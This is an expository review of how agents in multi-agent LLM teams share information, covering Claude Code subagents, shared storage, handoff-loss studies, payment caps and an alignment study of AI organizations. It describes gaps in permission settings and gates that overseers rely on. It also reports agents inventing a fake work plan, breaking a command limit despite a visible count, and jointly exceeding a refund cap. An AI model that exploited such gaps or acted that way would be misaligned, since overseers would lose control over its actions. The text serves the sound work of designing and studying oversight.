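Code review made more programs run but also left more of them incomplete, so it barely changed the overall score. Testing did somewhat better, probably because running the program gives the agents information none of them had before, while a reviewer only gives another opinion on the same code. MetaGPT's results fit this explanation. When its engineer could run the code, people had to make 0.83 corrections instead of 2.25.

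Deleting the role descriptions from the prompts caused the largest drop in ChatDev's overall score, to 0.22. For instance, without the instruction to prefer graphical interfaces, the programmer wrote programs that worked only from a command line. This effect came from what the prompt asked for, so it doesn't support the idea that a role helps by narrowing an agent's view. Removing the agents' ability to ask for details lowered the score to 0.31, which is better evidence that a channel mattered.

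Neither study tested stand-ups, sprints or retrospectives. Hong and colleagues list the lack of anything like a retrospective as a limitation, because MetaGPT started each project with no memory of earlier ones.

### Contexts and contacts in current harnesses

By late 2026, harnesses offer many more controls than these two frameworks had. Anthropic's Claude Code is a good example because its documentation is detailed. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a sub-agent starts with its own instructions, the brief, and a few facts such as the folder it works in, but not the conversation that led to the brief. Several sub-agents can run at once with different permissions, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*.

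Most sub-agents that start with a fresh context still load the project's standing instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md. If that file contains an error, such as "refunds: 14 days", the tester starts with the same mistake as the coders, even if the harness keeps their conversations separate. A developer can configure a sub-agent to start without the file. The harness can also give a sub-agent a memory that lasts across sessions, which, like a retrospective, can carry an old error into a new job.

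Claude Code's agent teams are more open. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which a lead agent starts several teammates. Each teammate has its own context and mailbox and can write to any other by name. A refund team built this way would have all 15 channels, even though no agent reads another's context. Anthropic recommends the feature for work that benefits from discussion, such as having five agents try to disprove each other's explanations of a bug.

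For a reporting line, a developer needs a contact list, which specifies the agents that each agent may address. Claude Code can enforce one kind of contact list. When an agent runs as the main session, the developer can specify which types of sub-agent it may start, and a request for any other type fails. Teammates are harder to restrict, because those that run inside the main terminal keep the messaging tool even if the developer forbids it. While teams are on, any sub-agent to which Claude gives a name also starts as a teammate, so a developer who planned a tree can end up with a team in which every agent can message every other.

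The harness identifies each message between agents as coming from another agent, not from the user, and a teammate can't approve an action on the user's behalf. In one permission mode, a classifier also checks each message before delivery and can block it. An overseer might use a similar filter to let the coders agree on units without sharing their assumptions about the refund policy, but someone would have to build a classifier for that purpose.

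### Tickets, files and gates

Claude Code's teams also have a shared task list, similar to a ticket board. A task can depend on other tasks, and no teammate can claim it until those are complete. If the refund team's testing task depends on both coding tasks, the tester can't start early. All teammates can see the list, so it controls the order of work but hides little from them. Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as complete, which blocks the tasks that depend on it.

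File and tool permissions restrict an agent more directly. A developer can list the tools a sub-agent may use or the ones it may not. A reviewer with only reading and searching tools can't repair the code it is judging. But developers can easily leave gaps. One of Anthropic's examples removes the tools for writing and editing files but keeps the command shell, which can also create files unless another rule stops it.

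The harness can also give each sub-agent a separate copy of the repository, the folder that holds the project's code and its history. It then rejects commands that would run in the main copy. This keeps coder B from overwriting coder A's work or seeing it half-finished. But each copy contains everything the team has already merged into the main version, so it hides only recent work.

A harness can drop a restriction without warning. If a developer misspells the name of a setting, Claude Code ignores the setting and still runs the sub-agent, possibly with every tool available. A role definition can limit which outside services a sub-agent reaches, such as the shop's payment provider, but the harness ignores that limit if the developer reuses the definition for a teammate inside the main terminal. An overseer should test each restriction by having the agent try to do what it forbids, because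 some restrictions listed in the configuration file may not be in force.

The same goes for stage gates. A teammate in planning mode can read but not edit, and it must send its plan to the lead for approval. But Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it, so no plan is ever rejected. A hook is more reliable. It is a script that the harness runs at a set moment, such as when a teammate tries to mark a task as complete. The script can run the tests and block completion if they fail. The task then stays open, and the teammate receives the reason.

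More gates slow the work. In *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, Caldeira and Banerjee compared a check after every agent with a single check at the end, using three agents that answered 50 questions about encyclopedia articles. The repeated checks raised the transparency score from 0.37 to 0.55 and the average time per question from 22 to 102 seconds. Task completion hardly changed. A language model assigned the scores, judging how clearly the agents explained their steps, so the gain in transparency may not mean that people could follow the work more easily.

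### Rules in the prompt and rules in the software

The two kinds of rule can be told apart by what happens when an agent tries to break one. If the harness returns an error, the software enforces the rule, but if the action succeeds, the rule exists only in the prompt and works only while the agent follows it.

Both kinds appear in *The hierarchical teams pattern*, a guide from Letta, which makes a platform for agents with long-term memory. Its example is a product launch with an executive, two managers and four workers. Each agent has tags such as "manager" or "engineering", and a messaging tool sends a message to every agent with matching tags. The executive's prompt instructs it to address only managers, but the tool doesn't prevent it from addressing workers, and Letta warns developers that this can happen by accident. The workers have no messaging tool, so they can't start a conversation.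 The harness also limits the executive to ten messages in one step and each manager to five, which prevents long chains of agents replying to each other.

Prompt rules are quick to write, and they let an agent make a sensible exception, such as contacting a worker directly when a manager has stopped responding. They suit restrictions that only save tokens, but they are a poor way to protect the tester's independence, because nobody will know about a breach unless the harness recorded it. Letta advises developers to compare the number of messages with the number they expected. That would reveal a flood of messages but would probably miss one forbidden message.

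### How shared storage reopens a channel

Letta's launch team has six reporting lines. All seven agents also have access to one searchable archive, where the workers store their findings. The backend engineer can't message the content writer, but it can put a note in the archive, where the content writer can find it. The archive therefore connects all 21 pairs of agents. Letta includes it so that departments can learn from each other, which is sensible for many projects. But the hierarchy then controls who gives instructions and has little effect on who knows what.

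The framework by Chen and colleagues similarly combines strict roles with open information. A developer lists the roles in a configuration file, and the software rejects any file with more than one accountable agent. The software then posts every intermediate message on a shared blackboard. Agents and people can both read the blackboard, so the design gives up containment but still lets people monitor the messages in one place.

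A code repository does the same thing less visibly. Suppose coder A adds the comment "customers have 14 days" above its calculation. The tester is allowed to read finished code, so it reads the comment too and may then write a test for 14 days. No agent has broken a rule in the visibility table. When Qian and colleagues measured how well a program matched its request, they first removed the comments, which could leak information into the score. A harness could also remove comments before passing code to a tester, although the reviewer might then miss an explanation it needs.

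The storage behind a messaging system can also become a channel. Claude Code keeps each teammate's mailbox as a file in the user's home folder, so a teammate with permission to read that folder could open messages addressed to others.

Shared files also differ from messages in their timing. A message alerts its recipient to new information, while a change to a file can go unnoticed. Mieczkowski and colleagues point out that agents working at the same time may act on outdated information or overwrite each other's progress. If coder B reads the refund record an hour before coder A changes it, they have different versions of it even though both used the same channel.

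The visibility table needs a column for every place where one agent can write and another can read, including the repository, the archive, the task list and the standing instructions. Developers can close some of these channels by splitting the archive between departments, or by giving each coder a separate copy of the repository with a gate before merging. They can rarely close all of them, because the coders' work has to be combined somewhere.

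### Faults in open-source agent systems

Restrictions and ordinary bugs in the harness both cause trouble when they block information that should have passed. For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed problem reports from 21 popular projects, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. They used a language model to select reports that seemed to concern agent teams, then checked the selection by hand, which left 944.

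The largest group of reports, at 22.0%, concerned the coordination and execution of the agents' work. Of these, 62 described failed coordination or handoffs, and 40 described agents running in the wrong order or not at all. In one project, a chain of agents stopped after the first. In another, the manager didn't delegate requests to the other agents. A further 14.7% of all reports concerned memory and shared state. Of these, 42 described context that disappeared between agents, and 36 described agents with different versions of the same information. One user found that the second agent often couldn't see what the first had stored. Rehman and colleagues conclude that most problems in the coordination group came from weak links between agents rather than the limits of any single agent.

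These figures suggest that a developer who closes a channel will have trouble telling a working restriction from a fault. If coder B never receives the unit, the harness may have blocked it or lost it. A log of what the harness delivered, refused and failed to deliver would show which happened.

The counts don't measure how often handoffs fail, because nobody knows how many succeeded. They probably also underestimate leaks. An agent that lacks a fact tends to produce a visible error, which somebody reports, but an agent usually keeps working after it receives a fact it shouldn't have. Rehman and colleagues describe a few such cases. One user of the framework AutoGen asked why an agent could use tools that belonged to another agent. Security problems made up only 0.3% of the reports, though that figure may reflect what users notice as much as how secure the systems are.

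Some of the faults damaged the record. AutoGen once stored messages from the agent that stands in for the user as if they came from the assistant, although the work had run correctly. In another project, a sub-agent used a tool successfully, but the event never appeared on the user's screen. If the refund team's harness had the first fault, an investigator might find the 14-day rule listed under the wrong agent and change a prompt that was already correct.

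## What is lost in briefs and summaries

An agent that can't see another agent's work depends on a brief or a summary of it. In the refund team, the coders work from the architect's tickets, and the manager judges the result from the architect's report. Some of what these texts omit matters. One example is what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption, in which a conclusion is passed on without the evidence for it. Several studies from 2026 try to measure this loss.

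### Why messages can't beat the evidence

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, treat an agent team as a network that receives evidence, passes messages along and ends in one decision. They prove that no such network can do better on average than a single ideal decision maker who sees all the evidence its agents saw. The team's decision depends only on that evidence and on randomness unrelated to the answer, so the single decision maker could do equally well by imitating the whole team, messages included, or use a better method if there is one. Adding a critic or a second reviewer that reads only what the team already has can't raise this limit.

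Ao and colleagues also calculate how much information a message loses. Suppose the last agent gives a probability for each possible answer and is scored by the logarithmic loss, −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the true answer. This loss is zero if the agent was certain and right, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Let Y be the answer, H all the evidence, and M the message that reaches the last agent. The lowest achievable average loss is higher with M than with H by exactly I(Y; H | M), the conditional mutual information between the answer and the evidence given the message. This is how much someone who has read the message could still learn about the answer from the evidence. If it is zero, the message, however short, has kept everything in the evidence that is relevant to the answer.

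*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example with two agents. A customer has ordered a part with one of two connectors. One agent knows which connector the customer ordered, and the other knows which one arrived. All four combinations are equally likely, and a manager has to decide whether the order was right. If each agent sends the manager its honest estimate of the probability that the connectors match, both estimates are always 50%, because knowing one connector reveals nothing about whether the two match. The manager's own estimate is then also 50%, which carries a penalty of one bit (using logarithms to base 2). With both facts, the penalty would be zero. The reports were accurate but left out everything the manager needed, which two equally short messages naming the connectors would have supplied.

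Losses are usually partial. If one agent sees both connectors and reports "match" or "no match", but is wrong in one case out of ten, the loss is 0.47 bits. If a second agent passes the report on with the same error rate, the manager gets the wrong answer 18% of the time and the loss rises to 0.68 bits. Losses accumulate along a chain, and a later agent can't recover what an earlier one dropped unless it has another source.

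The formula also predicts how a real model performs, at least on a small task. Chu and Shen gave each of two agents a noisy sensor reading and part of a code. They then combined the agents' probability estimates and compared the result with the answer of a model that read all the facts. Across nine versions of the task, the extra penalty with the open model Qwen3.5-27B was within 0.03 bits of the calculated loss. A smaller model deviated more because it also made mistakes in estimating probabilities and reading the facts.

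Ao and colleagues ran a cruder test. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered 200 multiple-choice questions with 90.7% accuracy when working alone. In the relays, only the first agent saw the question, and each later agent saw only the message before it. Accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, which is slightly worse than guessing. In the three-agent relay, the first agent had instructions to analyse the question without answering it, and nothing required it to repeat the four options, so a later agent could be left guessing between letters without knowing what they stood for. The results show how much accuracy can be lost with a very poor brief, but they are weak evidence of how much is lost with an ordinary one.

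Message format also mattered. On 50 of the questions, a three-agent relay got 75.2% right when it passed on four probabilities and 58.1% when it passed on prose. Probabilities worked here because the first agent had the whole question. They failed in the connector example because neither agent had enough information to form a useful opinion. This suggests that a tester on the refund team can safely report a verdict on a test it ran itself, but a coder that has seen half of an interface should report what it saw.

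### When the limit doesn't apply

The first assumption to check is that the extra agents bring in no new evidence, which isn't true of a tester that runs the code. When Ao and colleagues asked a model questions about invented entities, a lookup tool raised its accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%, but access to Wikipedia didn't help on ordinary general-knowledge questions. Running tests raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it, because the ideal decision maker also sees the results. The gain comes from the tests, which the agent that wrote the code could also have run.

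The theorem also assumes that the single decision maker uses its evidence perfectly, which real models don't do. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and told another which entry mattered. When the harness delivered the complete table in compressed form, Qwen3.5-27B found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. When the second agent first asked for the entry it needed and received only that, the model was right in all 25 cases, with a quarter of the message budget. It also got all 25 right from the full table when it had eight times as much room to reason. So a short message can work better than complete evidence when the model reading it is weak or has little room to reason, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

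The same task shows that letting the receiving agent ask questions can help. With smaller tables and a limit of 64 tokens, an agent that had to send its entries without knowing the question supported a correct answer in 74 of 100 cases. When the other agent could ask first, all 100 were correct. The advantage disappeared if everyone knew the question from the start, or if the sender used a code compact enough to fit the whole table. One model, Gemma, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges, so it did no better with a two-way channel than with a one-way channel. An architect writing a ticket for coder B also has to choose what to include without knowing what coder B will need, unless coder B can ask questions.

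The theorem is also only about the quality of one decision. It leaves out the effort of reading everything, and it doesn't distinguish a team where one error spreads everywhere from a team that contains the error, as long as their decisions are equally good. An overseer may accept somewhat worse decisions in exchange for a team that is easier to follow. But given the theorem, anyone who claims that restricted agents will decide better has to show it. Ao and colleagues add a useful rule for testing such claims. Both teams need the same outside evidence, and the last agent in each must see the same amount of text. Otherwise a gain may come from something like a search tool that only one team had.

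### How many findings reach the top

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) models teams in which sub-agents gather findings, such as test results or facts from web pages, and report them upward. It counts how many of these findings remain when the top agent writes its answer.

Suppose a task needs N findings, and an agent that receives b items keeps each one with probability r(b) = C × b^(−δ). C is the probability that it keeps an item that arrives alone, and δ sets how fast that probability falls as b increases. A single agent that receives all N findings keeps, on average, N × r(N) = C × N^(1−δ) of them.

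Now arrange the agents in k tiers. Each agent receives b = N^(1/k) items, and a finding has to survive k summaries to reach the answer. Its chance of doing so is (C × b^(−δ))^k. Since b^k = N, that equals C^k × N^(−δ), so C^k × N^(1−δ) findings survive. On the way down, each branch of the tree also contains k − 1 briefs from one agent to another. If each brief leads to the right work with probability μ, then the expected number of surviving findings is

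Y = C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^(1−δ)

The last factor depends only on the size of the task. Giving each agent a smaller context doesn't help in this model, because a finding faces less crowding at each tier but passes through more tiers, and the two effects cancel exactly. The only remaining effect is a penalty of C × μ for every tier after the first.

He's estimates are δ = 0.34, C = 0.571 and μ = 0.939. For a task with 100 findings they give:

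| Tiers | Findings that survive | Items the top agent takes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 100 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

In the two-tier team, ten sub-agents read ten findings each and keep each finding with a probability of 26%, so about 26 of the 100 findings reach the top agent. The top agent keeps 26% of those, or 6.8 on average. One brief in sixteen goes wrong, which reduces the average to 6.4. The single agent also loses most of its findings, but it summarizes only once.

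The estimate of δ comes from 600 recorded runs of a web research agent. The agent searched, received about ten results at a time and chose which pages to open. For each of 98,768 web addresses, He recorded how many addresses the agent already had when it arrived and whether the agent ever used it. Addresses that arrive late have fewer chances to be used, so He compared only those that arrived when the agent had a similar number of page openings left. With 6 to 12 openings left, the agent used 11.5% of the addresses that arrived when it already had 5 to 15, and 3.0% of those that arrived when it had over 250. A line fitted through all such groups gives δ = 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.38. Two other methods gave similar results. Some of this decline may be harmless, because the three-hundredth page on a subject often repeats an earlier one.

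### Does C describe a report?

The estimate of C is harder to defend. He took it from the same research agent by checking whether the agent, in its next turn after a search, named each result by its address or by distinctive words from its title. In the 550 cases where a search returned exactly one result, the agent named it 57.1% of the time.

No agent in this measurement reports to a superior. An agent may have been right to ignore a result because it was useless, and He acknowledges that the measurement counts such cases as losses. A useful result may also be missing from the next turn, because it stays in the agent's context and the agent can use it later. A sub-agent's final report is different, because its brief usually asks for everything relevant and the superior loses whatever the report omits. If a report kept a lone finding 90% of the time, an extra tier would lose about 15% of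 the findings instead of 46%.

The formula also fits the search data poorly. For searches with 5 to 41 results, the agent named roughly a third of them, regardless of the number. With ten results, it named 35%, while the formula gives 26%. Using 35% at both levels, a two-tier team would keep 11.8 of 100 findings, almost the same as the 11.9 that the formula gives for a single agent. But if a single agent also kept a third of whatever it received, it would keep 33, and adding the second tier would appear to lose far more findings than He estimates. The data are not enough to settle this, because one constant comes from the agent's next turn and the other from its behaviour over a whole session.

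The qualitative result is more certain than the numbers. A summary can't contain findings its author never had, so C and μ can't exceed 1, and in this model an extra tier never increases the number of findings that survive. He notes an exception if retention doesn't follow a power law. For example, if agents could summarize up to eight items almost perfectly but got much worse beyond that, more findings would survive if the work were divided into groups of about eight.

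*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tests written handoffs more directly. Liu built 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. In one, for example, the player has to set two dials to match two of the four lamps on the screen. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. A note of that length could hold enough information, since a model given one written by the world's designer won almost every time.

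All six models learned less in the chain. After eight lives, the chain had reached roughly the level the single agent reached after four, and it lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history. Liu then changed one thing at a time. When each new agent received the complete record, the loss disappeared, so changing agents did no harm in itself. When the notes stayed at 300 characters but their writers could read the record of every earlier life, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss on the worlds where the loss was largest. Notes by GPT-6.1 Sol then contained 47% of a world's rules, up from 24%. Telling the writers to include evidence or keep a structured list changed little.

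So most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Liu's explanation is that a writer can pass on only what it has understood, and some rules become visible only after several lives. The same could happen in a reporting line. If two coders each meet one odd refund, neither has a reason to mention it, and an architect who reads only their reports can't see the pattern. Liu's percentages may not carry over, because each agent in the chains reported to its successor rather than to a superior, but the remedy probably does. The architect should write its report to the manager from the coders' actual work, and the manager should be able to open that work too. This lets the upper tiers see more than He's model allows, but it makes their contexts longer.

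### Is the top agent protected from errors?

He's title gives integrity as the benefit gained in return for the lost findings. The top agent's context lasts for the whole task, while a sub-agent's context disappears when the sub-agent finishes, and any error in it would disappear too. With N findings and k tiers, if each item the top agent takes in is wrong with probability ε, and errors are independent, its context stays free of errors with probability (1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)). For 100 findings and an error rate of 2%, that probability is 13% with a single agent, 82% with two tiers and 91% with three.

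He assumed this protection and didn't measure it. The formula gives a summary of ten findings the same 2% chance of being wrong as a single finding, which is hard to believe. If a sub-agent reads "refunds within 14 days" on an outdated page, its report will probably repeat that figure. If every surviving finding instead keeps its own 2% risk, the 26 findings that reach the top of the two-tier team are all correct 59% of the time. That is still better than 13%, but the improvement comes from discarding findings, both true and false.

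Other work suggests that errors often spread from the agent that made them to later agents. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), a test of agent pipelines, an error in meaning affected an average of 0.93 steps in three-step pipelines and 4.67 in seven-step pipelines. Tool failures, which are easier to notice, didn't spread at all.

Summaries don't reliably filter out errors, even within one agent's work. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) notes that they "consolidate the model's current beliefs; they do not validate them." It describes a coding agent that had to audit 64 files in sixteen phases while its harness compressed its context 138 times. The agent skipped two phases, made up a "Phase 52" and audited finished files again under the invented plan. The summaries passed this plan on each time.

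He also found that only 7.8% of 7,244 recorded sessions of the coding tools Claude Code and Codex started a sub-agent. But the model recommends delegation in almost every session when ε is set to the rate at which tools returned errors (4.6%). He suspects the integrity formula is at fault, because it treats one wrong fact as total failure even though most tasks can still succeed with one. The advice to use two or three tiers depends on the same formula, so it is a guess about design rather than a finding.

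The better-supported benefit is lower token use. In He's data, the number of tokens a session consumed grew faster than its length, roughly as the number of rounds to the power 1.39, so several short contexts use fewer tokens than one long one. With the same budget, a two-tier team can look at more material than a single agent, and in the model it delivers more findings once the task is large enough, with the crossover at 403 findings. Few tasks are that large, since half of all sessions took in no more than 22 tool results in Claude Code, or 40 in Codex. The crossover also depends on C, and it would come earlier if reports keep more than search turns do.

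### Briefs that go wrong: the MAST study

Work can also go wrong as it is handed down, when an agent misreads its brief or does something other than the task it was given. The value of μ comes from the best-known study of such failures, by Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues. Their classification, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. They developed it by grounded theory, drawing the categories from records of agent teams at work rather than from a list fixed in advance.

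*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of failures of each type from an early version of the study, which used more than 200 records from seven frameworks. Specification issues, such as an agent disobeying its task, accounted for 41.8% of the failures. Misalignment between agents, which includes ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification, accounted for 36.9%. The remaining 21.3% were failures to check the work.

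Cemri's group later released a much larger collection. Experts labelled 150 records, and the group used a language model it had validated as a judge to label many more. He counts 1,642 records in the release, from seven frameworks, eight benchmarks and five models. Specification issues appear in 58.1% of them, misalignment in 53.3% and failures to check in 55.2%, while about a quarter show no failure at all. The earlier figures divide all failures among these three types, so they add up to 100%, while the later ones give the share of runs in which each type occurs at least once. The difference between the two sets therefore doesn't show that failures became more common.

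For misalignment, He was able to compare five frameworks by the number of handoffs in each run:

| Framework | Runs | Median handoffs | Runs with misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 429 | 4 | 63.2% |
| ChatDev | 330 | 14 | 62.1% |
| Magentic | 195 | 17 | 60.0% |
| AppWorld | 30 | 8 | 76.7% |
| HyperAgent | 28 | 4 | 82.1% |

The frameworks worked on different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank them. It also shows no simple link between handoffs and failures, since MetaGPT has far fewer handoffs than ChatDev but about the same failure rate.

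He had to convert a rate per run into a rate per brief. If each brief fails independently with probability q, a run with h handoffs avoids misalignment with probability (1 − q)^h. He also gave each framework a baseline failure rate that doesn't depend on handoffs. The best fit was q = 0.061, which makes μ = 0.939. With 14 handoffs, the formula predicts misalignment in 59% of runs, close to ChatDev's 62%. With four handoffs, it predicts 22%, so in this fit, most of MetaGPT's failures come from its baseline.

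That leaves very little evidence for μ. Almost all MetaGPT runs have exactly four handoffs, so they can't show the effect of a fifth. Only Magentic shows a clear rise in failures with the number of handoffs. Even there, failure may cause the extra handoffs, because a team that is already failing tends to repeat work and log more of them. Counting only derailed tasks and ignored input as failed briefs gives μ = 0.977. The formula also treats the whole branch below a failed brief as lost, although a sub-agent that misunderstood its task often returns something useful. He therefore presents 0.939 as a lower bound.

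Cemri's categories also fit some teams better than others. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), MAST describes systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of its failures, such as losing the conversation history or restarting the conversation, don't arise in the same form when each agent has its own private context. Private contexts introduce other failures, such as undiscovered capability, where the team never finds an agent that could have helped. They also make some familiar failures worse, such as failing to ask for clarification. An overseer who restricts channels may therefore replace some failures with others.

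MAST also does not compare restricted teams with open ones. If a framework with few channels has more misalignment, the cause could be that its agents lack information or that its tasks were harder. To measure what is lost in a handoff, an experiment would have to hold the task constant and change only what the agents receive.

### The Specification Gap experiment

Camilo Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, came close to that. The experiment used 51 programming tasks. Each task was to write a class, which is a set of functions that work on the same data. In one condition a single agent wrote all the functions. In the other, two agents wrote half each without communicating, and the harness joined their code. The tasks and the agents' instructions stayed the same while the shared specification shrank in four steps. All the agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025,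 and the score is the share of tests that the finished code passed:

| What the specification contained | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Short descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Names of the functions and their inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Scores in both conditions fell by about 33 points from the best specification to the worst. The two agents always scored about 30 to 35 points below the other condition, so a good specification helped them a great deal but didn't close the gap. The pattern was almost the same for the smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

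For the two agents, the largest drop, 15 points, came at the second step, when the specification lost its examples. Chacón Sartori emphasizes the third step, where the specification stops naming the data structures. An example settles several questions at once. If the architect's ticket had included "a $20 refund is stored as 2000", coder B would have known both the unit and the format, even if the architect had never thought of either as a decision.

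The gap between one agent and two is harder to interpret, because the conditions differed in more than the number of agents. The single agent could see the constructor, the code that sets up the shared data, while the two agents had to write their own. One of the two was also told to store data as lists, and the other as dictionaries, which look up each entry by a key. Code that expects one usually crashes on the other. The experiment also assigned functions to the two agents alternately, so functions that use the same data often went to different agents, whereas a competent architect following Parnas would have grouped them.

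In a second experiment, Chacón Sartori separated some of these factors by showing or hiding the constructor in both conditions. The scores are averages over the four specifications:

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Hiding the constructor lowered the two agents' score by 15 points, a fairly clean measure of the effect of one missing piece of information. Dividing the work lowered the score by 16 points when everyone could see the constructor and by 20 when nobody could. Chacón Sartori attributes this second drop to coordination in general, and argues that it can't be an artifact of the opposing instructions because it persists when both agents share a constructor. But the two agents still had those instructions, and the single agent didn't. Two copies of a model without opposing instructions would probably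 agree more often, since they share the same tendencies, and the experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be for them.

### Repairing the damage

The third experiment tested what a later agent needs to fix the problem. Two agents again wrote incompatible halves, this time from the barest specification, and a merging agent had to turn them into one working class. Some merging agents also received a conflict report, a program's list of where the two halves use different data structures.

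| What the merging agent received besides the code | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Bare specification | 52.7% |
| Bare specification and conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% |
| Full specification and conflict report | 82.3% |

Joining the halves without changes passed no tests, and a single agent with the full specification passed 88.3%. One task shows why the conflict report helped so little. The class kept student records, and the report correctly stated that one half stored them as a list and the other as a dictionary, but not which was right. The merging agent passed 14 of 31 tests with the bare specification alone, 2 with the report added, and 30 with the full specification instead.

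Ao and colleagues' theorem would predict this result. The program derives its report entirely from code that the merging agent can already read, so the report adds no evidence, though it might have saved a weak reader some work. The full specification, by contrast, contains facts that are not in the code. But the merging agent may not have merged anything. An agent with the full specification can write the class from scratch, and the merging agent scored nearly the same as the single agent that did so. If the merging agent also wrote the class from scratch, the two halves contributed little, and the team used three agents for work that one could have done.

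The conflict report may be more useful to an overseer than to an agent. It requires no model calls. Under the barest specification, the joined code failed in 29 of the 30 cases where the report flagged a conflict, although the report missed a third of all failures. Under the full specification, more than half of its warnings were false alarms. A run of correct warnings therefore suggests that the tickets have too little detail, and the overseer can ask the architect to add more instead of letting the coders read everything.

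Giving every agent the full specification creates a channel from its author to the whole team. The coders' notes can still be hidden from the tester, and a person has one document to check. But as with any shared file, mistakes in the specification reach every agent, including the tester, and it can contain only what its author knew at the time.

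## When no agent sees the whole task

Some rules, such as a limit on what one customer may receive in total, apply to the combined work of several agents. If each agent's brief covers only what it needs for its own part, the team can break such a rule even when every agent follows its instructions.

### A cap that no single payment breaks

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and LMU Munich, reports a clear case from a simulated company. Each service agent could give a customer up to $20 without asking anyone, but no customer was supposed to receive more than $40 in a quarter. One customer contacted five agents in turn without mentioning the earlier payments. The first three paid $15, $20 and $5, which used up the cap. The billing agent then paid $10 and the service-recovery agent paid $15, bringing the total to $65 even though every payment was within the $20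 limit.

If a local rule limits each of five agents to a $20 payment and a shared rule limits their total to $40, the agents can all obey the local rule and still pay up to $100 together. Checking each payment more strictly against the local rule won't detect the overspending, because no payment breaks that rule.

The company could lower the local limit to $8, since five times $8 is $40. No agent would then need to know anything about the others, and the total could never exceed the cap. But an agent whose customer deserved $15 couldn't pay it, even if the others had paid nothing. To use the whole cap flexibly, the company needs something that tracks the total and checks it against the cap before each payment.

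*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives the exact condition under which an agent can be sure of acting correctly on what it sees. Let Ω(x) be what the agent sees when the world is in state x, and let C(x) be the set of actions that are valid in that state. An agent that sees y can't distinguish between the states that produce y. It can guarantee a valid action exactly when at least one action is valid in all of those states, which means their sets C(x) share a member.

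Suppose the billing agent sees a justified claim for $10 but can't see earlier payments. The customer may have already received $20 or $40. If the cap is the only rule, refusing is valid in both cases. If the company also requires agents to pay justified claims whenever the cap allows it, the agent must pay in the first case and refuse in the second. No action is valid in both cases, so a smarter model would have the same problem.

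Heng tested this with tasks in which three different histories looked the same to the model. The model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the deciding event, but only between 12 and 17 when the event was hidden; guessing would solve about 13. Longer reasoning, extra reviewers and majority votes made no significant difference, but adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40.

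Showing agents the total may still not be enough. In another of Heng's experiments, a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 command runs. The team broke the limit in all five trials, and still broke it in four of five when the harness showed the agents a live count. When the harness refused the 21st command, they stayed within the limit every time and made about as much progress on the task. Five trials are very few, but checking at the moment of payment also makes sense logically, because two agents can both read a correct total of $30, each pay $10 at the same time, and leave the customer with $50.

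When an agent breaks a rule, an overseer has to find out whether the agent lacked the facts that would have revealed the violation or had them and ignored them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) makes this distinction and uses the term "policy-invisible violations" only for cases where those facts are absent from the agent's context. A new channel that supplies the missing facts can fix the first problem, while the second needs a rule in the software or an agent assigned to apply it.

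The refund team could run into the same trouble. Suppose the shop has a rule that it never gives back more than the customer paid. The architect's ticket tells coder A to refund the full price of a returned item, and another ticket tells coder B to offer a $10 voucher when a delivery was late. A customer who returns a late $20 item then receives $30 in refund and voucher. Neither coder can notice the conflict from its own ticket. The tester has the shop's requirements and could notice it, but only if the requirements state the rule and the tester checks both parts together. The architect had the best chance to see the conflict, because it wrote both tickets.

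### The AI organizations study

A payment cap is easy to check once somebody adds up the payments. An ethical constraint also depends on how the parts combine, but it is harder to check. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. The Anthropic study, which appeared in April 2026 and was later revised, uses 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one.

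In ten of the tasks, a consultancy answers a client's request for a proposal. Each request resembles a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%, and according to its data, poorer customers and some minority communities bring in the most money through late fees and refinancing. The team's managers, specialists and interns email the agents on their contact lists, and a communication director writes the final proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and asked it to simulate their discussion before writing.

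The other two tasks involve software. One is a news recommender that has to pick the 50 articles that will attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories tend to get more views. The other is a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. A project manager divides the work into tickets, and coding agents carry them out in a shared codebase.

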